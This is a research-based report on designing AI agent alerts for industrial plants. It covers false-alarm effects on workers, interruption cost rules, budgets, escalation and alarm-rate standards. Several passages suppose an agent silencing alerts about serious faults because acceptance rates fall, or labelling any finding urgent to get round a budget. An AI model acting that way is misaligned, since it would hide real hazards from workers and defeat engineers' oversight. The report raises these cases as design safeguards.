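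The cry-wolf effect, described by the psychologist Breznitz in a 1984 book, can make people respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them. The share of alarms that are correct seems to matter more than the number of errors alone. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites a 1995 experiment in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct but slowed down markedly when only 25% were.

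People also ignore some of the alarms from an unreliable system. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, which is called probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were correct, for example, they responded to roughly a quarter of them. The rest of the students responded to all the alarms or none.

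Matching the response rate to the rate of correct alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell correct alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are correct, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Probability matching also changes which detector is best. If *R* is the detector's recall and *r* is the share of correct alerts that workers respond to, the plant acts on a fraction *R* × *r* of its faults. Under probability matching, *r* equals the detector's precision, so this fraction is recall times precision.

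| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision | Faults that someone acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 17% | 16% |
| 0.001% | 95% | 66% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 80% | 63% | 50% |

Although the detector in the last row misses four times as many faults as the one in the first, technicians using it would act on far more of the plant's faults. These figures are only illustrative, because Bliss and colleagues tested nothing below 25% and the calculation assumes that technicians choose at random which alerts to investigate.

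Workers can often check some evidence before deciding how to respond to an alarm. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four experiments with 256 people, varying the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check an alarm, most ignored many of them once half or fewer were correct. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this effect, even when checking took more effort. Adding another task changed the result, so the benefit may be smaller when a technician is busy.

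For the pump, the data could be a vibration trend that the technician can open from the message. This remedy requires a measurement that a technician can interpret, but not a better detector. A graph of the agent's anomaly score would only repeat the agent's conclusion.

### Why air-traffic controllers kept responding

The best evidence against a universal cry-wolf effect comes from working air-traffic controllers. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined aircraft tracks around 495 alerts from live operations, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with higher false-alert rates left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored correct alerts or responded to them later. The companion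 paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and found that those with higher false-alert rates did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

About 55% of these alerts were correct, almost the same share as for the false-alert aid in the joystick experiment (40 of 72). The students took four times as long to respond, but the controllers showed no sign of delay. Controllers are trained professionals, but they also watch the aircraft themselves and had often changed a flight path before the alert sounded, so the alert was mostly a second opinion.

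A technician who receives an agent's alert about a bearing, by contrast, has usually not been following the vibration. When a conflict was hard to visualize, the controllers relied more on the system's silence and complied less with its alerts. Early bearing damage is also hard to see, so technicians may not tolerate false alerts as well as controllers do.

A count of unanswered alerts is a poor measure of distrust on its own, because workers are right to ignore alerts that need no action. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at the centres handling aircraft between airports were nuisances. A plant should therefore measure how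 workers respond to alerts that turned out to be correct.

Even controllers may stop responding if precision is low enough. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system and classified 313 as false, a precision of 0.6%. That is far below anything in the study of 495 alerts and also below the example plant's 1.9%.

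### Drivers who ignored the warnings

Warnings can also fail to help when people can see the hazard themselves. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), 48 young licensed drivers recruited through a university watched dashcam videos. Half the videos contained a hazard, and half came with a series of beeps as a warning. The presence or absence of beeps was correct in 80% of videos for one group and in 50%, no better than chance, for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without warnings.

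Probability matching would predict a clear difference between the groups. They may have performed similarly partly because the task was easy. Drivers located about 93% of hazards correctly, so they had little room to improve. But in an earlier experiment with 46 drivers, where the beeps were sometimes missing but never false, drivers responded faster with a warning, even if it came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. Song and Wolfe attribute much of the difference between the experiments to false alerts, although the earlier one also differed in having a hazard in every video.

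They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alerts in a session rather than a certain rate. Even the group with the more reliable warnings heard about 20 false ones, whereas several simulator studies in which unreliable warnings remained useful had eight or fewer false warnings. If a similar limit applied in the example plant, a person who received all 24 daily false alerts would reach 20 on the first day. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, reaching 20 would take more than a week. Nobody has established such a limit for alerts spread over weeks, but the possibility is a reason to avoid sending every early alert to the same technician.

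### The first alerts

Where an error falls in a sequence of alerts can matter too. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) tested 80 drivers in a simulator. The drivers' average age was 53, and only ten had been recruited as students. Each drove for about half an hour and received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. Either the first or the second alert was false.

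When drivers' first alert was correct, they delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.6 seconds. Drivers who had already received a false alert delayed it by an average of 8.5 seconds at their first correct alert. By the third alert, the averages were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, so a single correct alert largely removed the difference between the groups.

The recovery is encouraging, but it would take much longer in a plant. At a precision of 1.9%, technicians would receive about 50 false alerts on average before the first correct one. A new agent should therefore start in shadow mode, with its verdicts recorded but not shown to the workers who run the plant. Its first alerts can then cover the faults it detects most precisely.

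### Feedback on each decision

People who use a good decision aid often make worse decisions than the aid would alone. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) studied this with 80 students at Tel Aviv University in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. The students did a simplified quality check, judging from the length of bars on a screen whether each product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty.

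Each student made 60 decisions alone and then, after training, 200 with an aid that recommended "Sort out" or "Pass". Both recommendations were correct 90% of the time for half the students, which made the aid better than they were, and 70% of the time for the rest, which made it worse. All the students were told in training whether their decisions were right, but only half of each group still received this feedback during the 200 decisions with the aid.

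Without the aid, the students had an average *d*′ of 1.8, equivalent to about 82% correct decisions if they made both kinds of error equally often. The percentages below use the same conversion. Compliance and reliance measure how far the aid's recommendation shifted a student's threshold for rejecting a product, with 0 meaning no influence.

| | 90% aid, feedback | 90% aid, no feedback | 70% aid, feedback | 70% aid, no feedback |
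|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*′ of student and aid together | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Approximate share correct | 89% | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| Compliance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone. With feedback, they came close to the 90% they would have achieved by always following the aid. Even with feedback, students with the worse aid kept taking some of its advice and did worse than they had alone. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students also kept responding to warnings that carried no valid information.

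Students' self-confidence did not predict how much they used the aid, and their trust in it predicted only reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected people to use an aid when they trusted it more than themselves, but suspect that the students treated the task as teamwork and felt they should contribute to the decision themselves as well as take some of the aid's advice. The researchers recommend combining a person and an aid only when each has something different to offer, and otherwise giving the decision to whichever is better.

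In this experiment, the students and the aid judged the same thing. A technician who goes to the pump can find a loose cable or feel that the housing is hot, so the case for involving a person is stronger there than it is for an analyst who looks at the same vibration graph as the agent.

Feedback is also harder to provide in a plant. The students received it immediately, while a technician may wait days to learn whether a bearing was damaged. If nobody inspects the machine after an alert, workers don't learn whether the alert was correct, and their distrust can persist after the agent has improved. A plant can reduce this problem by sending each inspection's result to everyone who received the alert and inspecting a random sample of the machines whose alerts workers dismissed.

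A trust survey would not have shown the benefit of feedback. Students with the better aid rated their trust in it almost the same with and without feedback, but they relied on the aid twice as much when they received feedback. Plants should judge an intervention by whether workers respond to correct alerts sooner or more often.

### Telling workers how often the agent is wrong

Another option is to disclose the error rate in advance. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 70 people from a Canadian university, average age 20, who looked for mines in sonar images. They usually had help from a detector that was about 83% accurate. On one setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of images without a mine and missed 11 of 50 mines; on the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed five. The researchers told half the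 participants which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

The informed participants trusted the detector more, but they were no better at finding mines. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the detector was set to do so, while informed participants kept roughly the same standard on both settings. Telling technicians when engineers adjust the agent's threshold could therefore help a plant, because technicians who know about the change are less likely to take extra alerts as a sign of extra faults.

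The detector was of little use to these participants. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time without it, compared with 81% and 82% with it. Trusting such a detector more is not an improvement, so a plant should disclose error rates to help workers decide what to do with an alert, not to raise their trust.

For that purpose, an agent's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is more useful than its false-positive rate. A technician in the example plant who hears that the agent has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would probably expect nearly every alert to be real, but only about one in 50 is. Separate precision figures for different kinds of fault are particularly useful. Knocton and colleagues disclosed the false-positive rate. Because half their images contained a mine, precision was 79% even in the setting with more false alarms. They suggest testing the disclosure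 of precision in future research.

### When a language model writes the alert

None of these experiments tested plant operators or alerts written by a language model. The warnings were lights, sounds, boxes on a screen or fixed phrases, and only the air-traffic controllers were doing their own jobs. The results are a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect, but not to the response rate a particular plant should expect.

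A written explanation could make false alerts less damaging. Song and Wolfe cite driving studies in which people kept complying more with unneeded warnings if they could see a plausible reason for them. A technician may likewise forgive a needless trip to the pump if the message correctly reported that vibration had doubled after a change in load. But a fluent explanation could also make a wrong diagnosis convincing, and accepting it without checking is a different problem from alert fatigue.

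A plant can measure both effects by randomly sending some non-urgent alerts with an explanation and others with only the reading and its trend. It should then compare how often technicians inspect the machine, how long they take and how often they still find the real fault when the explanation names the wrong part.

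## Deciding when to interrupt a worker

Even an alert that workers trust has a cost, because it takes someone away from other work or wakes them up. When the agent suspects a fault in the cooling-water pump, it can do one of four things:

- Interrupt now, by phoning the on-call technician or sounding a signal in the control room.
- Wait for a better moment, such as when the technician has finished the current job.
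- Add the finding to a list that an analyst reviews at a set time.
- Stay silent and keep watching, recording the evidence and checking again when new readings arrive.

### The interruption rule

Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *D* the loss the plant avoids if someone hears about a real fault now instead of later, and *C* the cost of interrupting that person. The plant pays *C* whether or not the fault is real, but it saves *D* only if it is. The agent should therefore interrupt now when

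*p* × *D* > *C*.

If telling someone later also has a cost, *C* is the extra cost of doing it now.

This rule comes from research on office software. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper from Microsoft Research, studied mixed-initiative systems, in which a person and an automated assistant can each take the lead. The test system, LookOut, read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. If an unwanted action does harm *H* and a wanted one brings a benefit *B*, acting is better when the probability is above

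*p** = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

For a plant alert, *H* is the cost of the interruption, *C*. The benefit is *D* − *C*, because the interruption has this cost even when the fault is real. The threshold is then *C*/*D*, as in the rule above.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; written in 1999) compares alerting a user now with alerting them later, which it defines as when they would next check for messages without prompting. In a plant, "later" might be when the analyst opens the list at eight, or when an ordinary alarm sounds. If that alarm is seconds away, *D* may be small even for a serious fault. *D* is zero if nobody can do anything about the fault before the later time.

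A related method had already helped people monitor equipment. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; originally a 1995 conference paper) describes Vista, software that NASA engineers used to monitor the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. An expert estimated how quickly the chance of destroying an engine would rise if a burn continued during a propellant failure. Early versions of Vista could rank possible faults by the expected harm from a delay in reviewing them, which can differ from their order by probability.

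### A worn bearing and a loss of cooling

Suppose that at two in the morning the agent is 90% sure the pump's bearing is damaged, but the bearing probably has weeks left. If the damage is real, the chance of failure before eight is 0.2%, and an unexpected failure would cost $10,000 more than a planned repair. Waking a technician costs $300, including call-out pay and lost sleep.

On another night, the agent estimates a 20% chance that the plant is losing its cooling and will stop in about seven minutes. A stop costs $20,000, as assumed in *OperAItor*. An operator alerted now has an 80% chance of preventing the stop, but no chance if alerted after seven minutes. The operator is already awake, and interrupting them costs $100. All figures except the $20,000 are invented for illustration.

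| | Worn bearing | Loss of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the fault is real, *p* | 90% | 20% |
| Loss avoided by telling someone now, *D* | $20 | $16,000 |
| Expected benefit, *p* × *D* | $18 | $3,200 |
| Cost of interrupting, *C* | $300 | $100 |
| Best action | Add it to the list for eight o'clock | Interrupt now |

The agent should interrupt the worker only about the cooling, even though it is much less certain about that than about the bearing. A night call costs $100 and would save only $20 on the bearing, so it isn't justified even if the agent is completely certain about the bearing. A call about the cooling could save $16,000, so it is justified if the probability of that loss is above $100/$16,000, or about 0.6%.

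The right decision changes as the bearing wears. With *p* still at 90%, waking the technician becomes worthwhile once the chance of failure before eight exceeds 3.3%. The agent therefore has to repeat the calculation whenever new readings arrive.

The cooling calculation assumes that nothing else would warn the operator. If a low-flow alarm would sound in a minute and still leave the operator a 75% chance of preventing the stop, the agent's alert would raise that chance by only five percentage points. *D* would fall to $1,000 and the expected benefit to $200, so the alert would still be worthwhile, but not by much.

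A break-even probability of 0.6% also means that, at the threshold, about 159 of every 160 alerts would be false. The $100 leaves out the learned distrust those alerts would cause. Suppose each false alert lowers the chance that the operator prevents the next real stop by one percentage point, at an expected cost of *F* = $200. The rule becomes

*p* × *D* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*,

and the break-even probability rises to 1.9%. Nobody has measured *F* for an industrial agent, and the damage could last for more than one fault. A designer who leaves it out will set the threshold too low.

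The agent should add a finding to the list if someone would act on it, and otherwise stay silent. Below the 1% break-even calculated earlier for a $100 inspection, the agent can wait for more readings. If a bearing has a 1% chance of being damaged and would last for weeks even if it were, waiting another day risks less than a dollar.

LookOut could also ask the user. A question is less disruptive than an unwanted action but less useful than the right one, so it suits cases where the probability that the user wants the action is intermediate. Before sending a full alert, the pump agent could ask the operator whether someone has isolated the pump, if there is time for an answer.

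### PRISM and the probability of acceptance

Recent research on language-model assistants uses a similar rule but adds the chance that the user will accept the help. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, published in February, estimate two probabilities, that the user needs help (*p*ₙ) and that the user would accept it if offered (*p*ₐ). If an unwanted offer costs *C*₁ and missed help costs *C*₂, the assistant should speak when

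*p*ₐ ≥ *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *p*ₙ*C*₂).

The more likely the user is to need help, the lower the chance of acceptance the assistant requires.

| Probability that help is needed | Required acceptance if missed help costs twice as much as an unwanted offer | Required acceptance if it costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 71% | 56% |
| 10% | 83% | 71% |

If the estimated acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, the model makes a second, slower assessment. In one comparison, this happened in about 11% of cases. The second assessment raised the F1 score from 83.1% to 88.2% and added only 20 milliseconds to the slowest responses. A plant could similarly run a detailed diagnosis only when the result might change whether the agent interrupts.

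Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 held-back clips from ProactiveBench, a set of recorded events from coding, writing and daily life. Three language models voted on whether each offer of help was needed and likely to be accepted, and their judgments matched those of human volunteers 89% of the time. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with PRISM had 77% precision and 99% recall. An earlier model built for the same task had 50% precision and 100% recall, so PRISM cut the share of unwanted offers from about half to under a quarter. DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that supplied the training examples for the PRISM model, had 72% precision.

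The same base model without this training did not benefit from the adaptive threshold. Its probabilities were uncalibrated, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 worked best.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 72.0% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| Based on the two costs | 59.7% | 38.5% | 46.8% |
| Based on the costs and the estimated need | 68.3% | 72.4% | 70.3% |

Fu and colleagues blame the poor estimates of need. That is plausible, but another possible cause is that the code doesn't use the published formula. In that formula, taking account of need can only raise the threshold above the one based on costs alone, so it should never increase recall, yet in the test it almost doubled recall. An appendix describes the code as using a formula in which the threshold rises with need instead of falling, which would fit the results better. According to the appendix, all the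 reported results use this version, so even the good results may not test the published formula.

A plant should therefore begin with a simple threshold for each type of fault and replace it only if an adaptive one does better on the plant's own records. Calibration alone may not help much. In PRISM's trained model, calibration almost halved the error in the estimates of need but raised F1 by less than one point.

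### Why acceptance is a dangerous signal in a plant

PRISM's formula penalizes silence only if the user needed help and would have accepted it. This makes sense for an assistant that offers to tidy up code, but a damaged bearing will fail whether or not the technician would have welcomed the alert.

Suppose a plant uses PRISM's formula, sets the penalty for missed help at twice the penalty for an unwanted offer, and has an agent that is 90% sure a bearing needs attention. The agent then sends an alert only if the technician is at least 36% likely to accept it. A technician who accepts 60% of alerts would receive this one. If a month of false alerts lowers that rate to 30%, the agent sends no alert about an identical fault. The technician then cannot see whether the agent has improved, and the agent gets no new responses from which to revise its estimate of the technician's acceptance rate.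 Because the number of alerts falls, the plant may appear to have solved its alert fatigue.

It is reasonable to consider how likely the recipient is to respond, because an alert that nobody acts on saves nothing. If *a* is that probability, the expected benefit is *a* × *p* × *D*. For a fault with *p* = 90%, *D* = $500 and *C* = $200, alerting a technician who responds 30% of the time has an expected benefit of $135, which is less than *C*, so the message is not worth sending to that person. Alerting a supervisor who responds 80% of the time has an expected benefit of $360, so the agent should contact the supervisor instead.

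Low acceptance is a reason to change an alert's recipient, channel or evidence, but it should never be enough to silence an alert about a serious fault. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk and call for hard safety constraints to stop their method from suppressing critical security warnings.

A fall in the number of alerts is poor evidence of good judgement. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tested assistants that watch video and decide when to speak. One system made fewer unnecessary interventions than its rivals because it missed nearly every moment when it should have spoken, and its F1 score was only 1.09%.

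### Interruption budgets

An interruption budget limits how often an agent may interrupt someone, however useful each interruption seems. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, October 2026) tested budgets on eight language models doing customer-service and shopping tasks. The agents could ask simulated users for missing details, such as a preferred size.

The researchers priced each question at between one and three units of attention. Another language model rated how easy the question was to read, *r*, from 0 to 20, and how useful the answer was likely to be, *v*, from 0 to 10. The price was

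1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10).

A clear, useful question with *r* = 18 and *v* = 9 has a burden score of 1.2, while a confusing one with *r* = 10 and *v* = 2, perhaps because the agent could have looked up the answer, has a score of 2.3. Two human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher burden score more tiring 75% of the time.

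Without a budget, the agents earned an average of 49.4 points out of 100 for completing their tasks.

| Questions allowed per task | Attention cost saved | Task points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86–94% of their total points under the budgets, but this overstates how well the budgets worked, because the agents could earn many of those points without asking anything. A limit of one question removed about half the benefit of asking. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16%, so a limit enforced by software was much more effective than an instruction.

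The agent saved another 13% under the same budgets, with little loss of points, by checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers. A plant agent could check the maintenance log before asking whether anyone has greased the bearing.

The best budget also depended on the model. When the researchers valued each unit of attention at three task points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. A plant that changes its model should therefore review the budget.

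The questions in this study went to simulated customers, and forgetting a shoe size does much less harm than missing a fault. The study supports limiting routine questions and minor findings, but it does not show how many fault alerts an operator can safely receive.

### A serious fault after the budget is spent

In the study, once an agent had used up its budget, the software blocked further optional questions and the agent continued without answers. A plant that applied this rule to every alert could miss a loss of cooling because ten earlier messages about loose cables had used up the budget.

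Zhang and colleagues exempted exchanges that the task's rules required, such as checking a customer's identity. A plant needs a similar exemption for faults that could injure someone, stop the process or destroy equipment before the next review of the list. Once the technician's budget is used up, the agent adds findings about slow wear to the list but still sends exempt alerts to the technician. Alarms from the control system and the safety instrumented system should never count towards the agent's budget or wait for its approval.

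The exemption could become a loophole if the agent can label any finding urgent. Engineers should define the exempt faults in advance, based on their consequences and the time available to respond, and software outside the language model should apply that definition. The agent can still misjudge a fault, so the plant should review every exempt alert that turns out to be false. If exempt alerts regularly exceed the budget, engineers should repair the equipment or correct the detector before considering a larger budget.

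Raising the assumed cost of an interruption with each message works better than reserving part of the message budget for emergencies. If two of ten messages were reserved, a third emergency alert would still be blocked. Instead, each message could add $20 to the assumed cost of the next one during a shift, so that minor findings soon go to the list. After ten messages, *C* for the operator would be $300, still far below the $3,200 expected benefit of an alert about the cooling.

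### Finding a better moment

Most advice on timing is to interrupt people between tasks. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) recommends interrupting at task boundaries or during routine work, letting people note where they are before they switch, and giving them hints to help them resume.

Evidence from real work comes from software development. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional programmers for five days while an assistant made 229 unrequested offers to improve their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of offers made just after they had committed work (saved it as a finished step) and dismissed 62% of those made mid-task. But the mid-task offers appeared after a programmer had rejected an edit by the AI, so some dismissals may reflect irritation with the assistant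 more than bad timing.

Laboratory results are also mixed. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) had 48 students perform six short subtasks in a fixed order, expecting them to remember the sequence as two groups of three. Interruptions before the third subtask, within a group, made it harder to resume than interruptions before the fourth, where the second group began. Interruptions before the second subtask also fell within a group, but they were less harmful than those before the third. Hirsch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which better-timed interruptions reduced annoyance but did not help people resume their work.

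The agent can look for breaks between tasks in records the plant already keeps, such as a closed work order, a returned permit or the last step of a start-up procedure. Using a language model to pick the right moment is less reliable. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, for *ProAgentBench*. The participants turned to AI in bursts separated by long gaps, but a language model choosing from the same moments spread its interactions much more evenly.

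Waiting also needs a limit. If the expected loss grows at a steady rate of *p* × *k* per hour, where *k* is the hourly loss from a real fault, and a better moment would reduce the cost of interrupting from *C*₁ to *C*₂, the agent should wait no longer than

(*C*₁ − *C*₂) / (*p* × *k*).

Suppose a technician is aligning a shaft, and an interruption would cost $60 now but $10 after the job. For the bearing with weeks left, the 0.2% chance of failure in six hours makes *k* about $3.30 an hour, so the message can wait almost 17 hours. If that chance were 50%, *k* would be about $830 an hour and the message could wait only four minutes.

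Waiting can also let the agent combine messages. If each interruption costs $100, a finding with an expected benefit of $30 doesn't justify one, but a single message about five such findings is worthwhile if it costs less than $150. Horvitz and colleagues use this calculation for email, and warn that adding up the benefits overstates the total when the messages concern the same thing. The agent should therefore count five symptoms of one worn bearing as one finding.

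The agent should check a held message again before sending it. *FLUID* (2026), an assistant that guides people through physical tasks, discards a held message if the user has moved on from the step it concerns. A plant agent should drop a message about high vibration if a technician has since tightened the loose sensor, or send it sooner if the vibration has doubled.

### Shift handover

Workers have to remember what their colleagues tell them during a shift handover, so interrupting them then may do harm, even though the handover looks like a natural boundary. In the experiments in *Huh, what did they say again?*, people were interrupted while listening to material they later had to recall. Interruptions harmed recall more when they came late in the material or required harder decisions. The experiments did not involve industrial plants, but they are a reason to avoid sending routine messages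 during the spoken briefing.

The agent could finish its list before the briefing begins, so the outgoing shift can go through it with the incoming one. An urgent alert should still interrupt the briefing. Each shift may assume the other is dealing with it, so the alert should go to the person in charge at that moment and stay open until a named person on the new shift accepts it.

### Choosing the recipient and escalating

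Two physics laboratories have working rules for who receives an alarm and when. Both use ordinary software without a language model.

The ICARUS cooling plant at Fermilab holds non-critical alarms until business hours and sends critical ones at any time. According to *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab*, engineers usually set critical alarms at a more extreme limit than non-critical ones. A problem that starts as a non-critical alarm can therefore still wake someone if it gets worse overnight. One named coordinator carries the phone that receives the alarm texts, so it is clear who responds first.

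The second rule is to escalate alarms that nobody resolves. *Doberman* (Grigat, Masson and Schumann, 2026) describes monitoring software developed at the University of Freiburg for small and medium-sized experiments. Each alarm starts at a set level, which rises if the alarm hasn't cleared after a certain number of messages. Shift staff handle routine alarms, while experts receive the severe ones. Depending on the level, the software sends emails, text messages or automated phone calls. It pauses after each message to avoid flooding people. Engineers set the length of the pause and the number of messages before escalation.

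How long a background agent waits before contacting the next person should depend on the fault. Suppose a cooling loss will stop the plant in seven minutes, starting the standby pump takes three, and the agent can try three people in turn. The third person must hear within four minutes, so the agent can wait at most two minutes between contacts. A ten-minute wait before calling the supervisor might suit a work-order approval, but in this case the plant would stop before the call.

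An acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen the message. The agent can then pause escalation for as long as the response should take, but it should resume escalating if the flow has not recovered by then. If the first message goes to someone who can't start the pump, such as a vibration analyst, the pause wastes time that the operator needed.

The message should also state how long the worker has. In *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions* (Knight, Palada and colleagues, 2025), 312 people played a nurse in a simulated intensive care unit. They accepted interruptions more readily from a colleague who was under greater time pressure than they were. But when deciding whether to interrupt someone else, they tended to do so, and time pressure affected the decision only when it was very high. Workers may therefore be better at deciding whether to accept an interruption than whether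 to cause one, which is a reason to set escalation times in advance.

When a background agent sends no alerts, it may have found nothing or it may have failed. Doberman's main process regularly updates a file on another computer, where a separate program raises an alarm if the updates stop. The agent needs a similar check before anyone can take a lack of alerts to mean that it has found nothing.

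### Who sets the costs

People disagree about the numbers that go into the interruption rule. If a technician values an undisturbed night at $300, the agent should call about the bearing fault it is 90% certain of when the chance of failure before eight exceeds 3.3%. A manager who counts only the $100 in call-out pay would set the limit at 1.1%. Neither is neutral, because the manager pays for a broken pump and the technician loses sleep.

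LookOut let its users set the values or choose the probabilities at which it would ask or act. That works when the same person bears the harm from both delays and interruptions. Horvitz and Barry obtained the losses for the Space Shuttle from experts. A plant could combine these approaches by having process and maintenance engineers estimate the loss from a delayed response, while the people who receive the alerts help decide how much weight to give interruptions. A named manager would then settle disagreements and record the reasons. The plant should not adopt suppliers' default settings without considering them.

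It is harder to decide whether the agent may learn the cost of an interruption from workers' behaviour. This cost changes from minute to minute, and nobody can write down a value for every situation. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, a 2003 paper by Horvitz and Johnson Apacible, describes models that learn from data to predict the cost. LookOut also learned how long to wait before offering help by recording how long its users spent reading messages of different lengths.

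Workers' responses to alerts don't reliably show how disruptive an interruption was. A technician may dismiss an alert because it came at a bad time, because it was wrong, or because the last twenty were wrong. An agent that treats every dismissal as evidence that the interruption was too disruptive will send fewer alerts after false ones, even if the risk of a fault stays the same. Workers may also answer promptly because a supervisor is watching, which would make interruptions seem less disruptive than they are.

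A cautious compromise is to let the agent learn when routine messages are least disruptive, within limits that workers can see and change. Engineers should decide how much weight to give the harm from a missed fault, and the agent should not reduce that weight, however many alerts workers dismiss. The evidence that an agent can learn how disruptive an interruption will be comes from office software, so a plant should first compare the learned timing with a fixed schedule, using only findings that can safely wait.

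## Keeping the number of alerts manageable and writing alerts people can act on

The interruption rule applies to one message at a time, but workers receive the agent's messages on top of the plant's other alarms and messages. An operator who has had 40 alarms in the past ten minutes may never read an alert that would be worth the interruption on a quiet night. The designer therefore needs to know how many alarms a person can handle and how many already arrive.

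### Limits for a control room

Most plants take their limits on the number of alarms from the ISA-18.2 standard and the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's guide, EEMUA 191. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines the figures from both for a single operator's console.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
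| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

One alarm every ten minutes adds up to 144 a day. An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. A console that just meets the target of being in flood no more than 1% of the time is in flood for about seven hours a month.

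The average assumes that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. Reising and Montgomery (2005) report in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* that EEMUA wrote its guide after a British government survey found about five alarms every ten minutes. Researchers later found support for the flood limit by analysing videos of operators handling upsets in a training simulator. They estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. If operators should be busy at most 80% of the time, they need 49/0.8 ≈ 61 seconds per alarm, which allows about ten alarms in ten minutes.

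Two experiments at Louisiana State University, described in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, suggest that the flood limit is cautious. Students running a simulated pipeline responded as quickly at ten alarms per ten minutes as at one, but slowed down at 20. In hour-long runs, professional operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms per ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30. A queue began to form at 30, as expected, because 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes to handle. The participants had no other duties, however, so 30 is closer to the rate at which operators fall behind than to a sensible target.

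The figures in the table come from the 2016 version of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA's guide. The 2016 version is still current, though ISA has begun work on a third version. EEMUA's guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), which treats alerts separately from alarms. A 2026 press release from Emerson still cites one alarm every ten minutes as the guide's limit for steady operation, so the best-known figure seems unchanged. A plant should check the other EEMUA limits against the new edition before writing them into a supplier's contract.

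### What plants and ships record

Few of the sites researchers have measured meet these limits. Wang and colleagues combined several older surveys with their own data from a Chinese power station. Reising and Montgomery measured 37 consoles, mostly in North America. The newest figures are from ships and appear in Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) and Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*.

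| Where | When | Average per ten minutes | Worst ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 plants in a British survey | 1990s | 2 to 33, depending on the plant | 72 to 625 |
| 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles | Early 2000s | 2.3 | Over 100 at 24 of the consoles |
| 29 Japanese chemical plants | Before 2015 | Up to 7.5 per operator | – |
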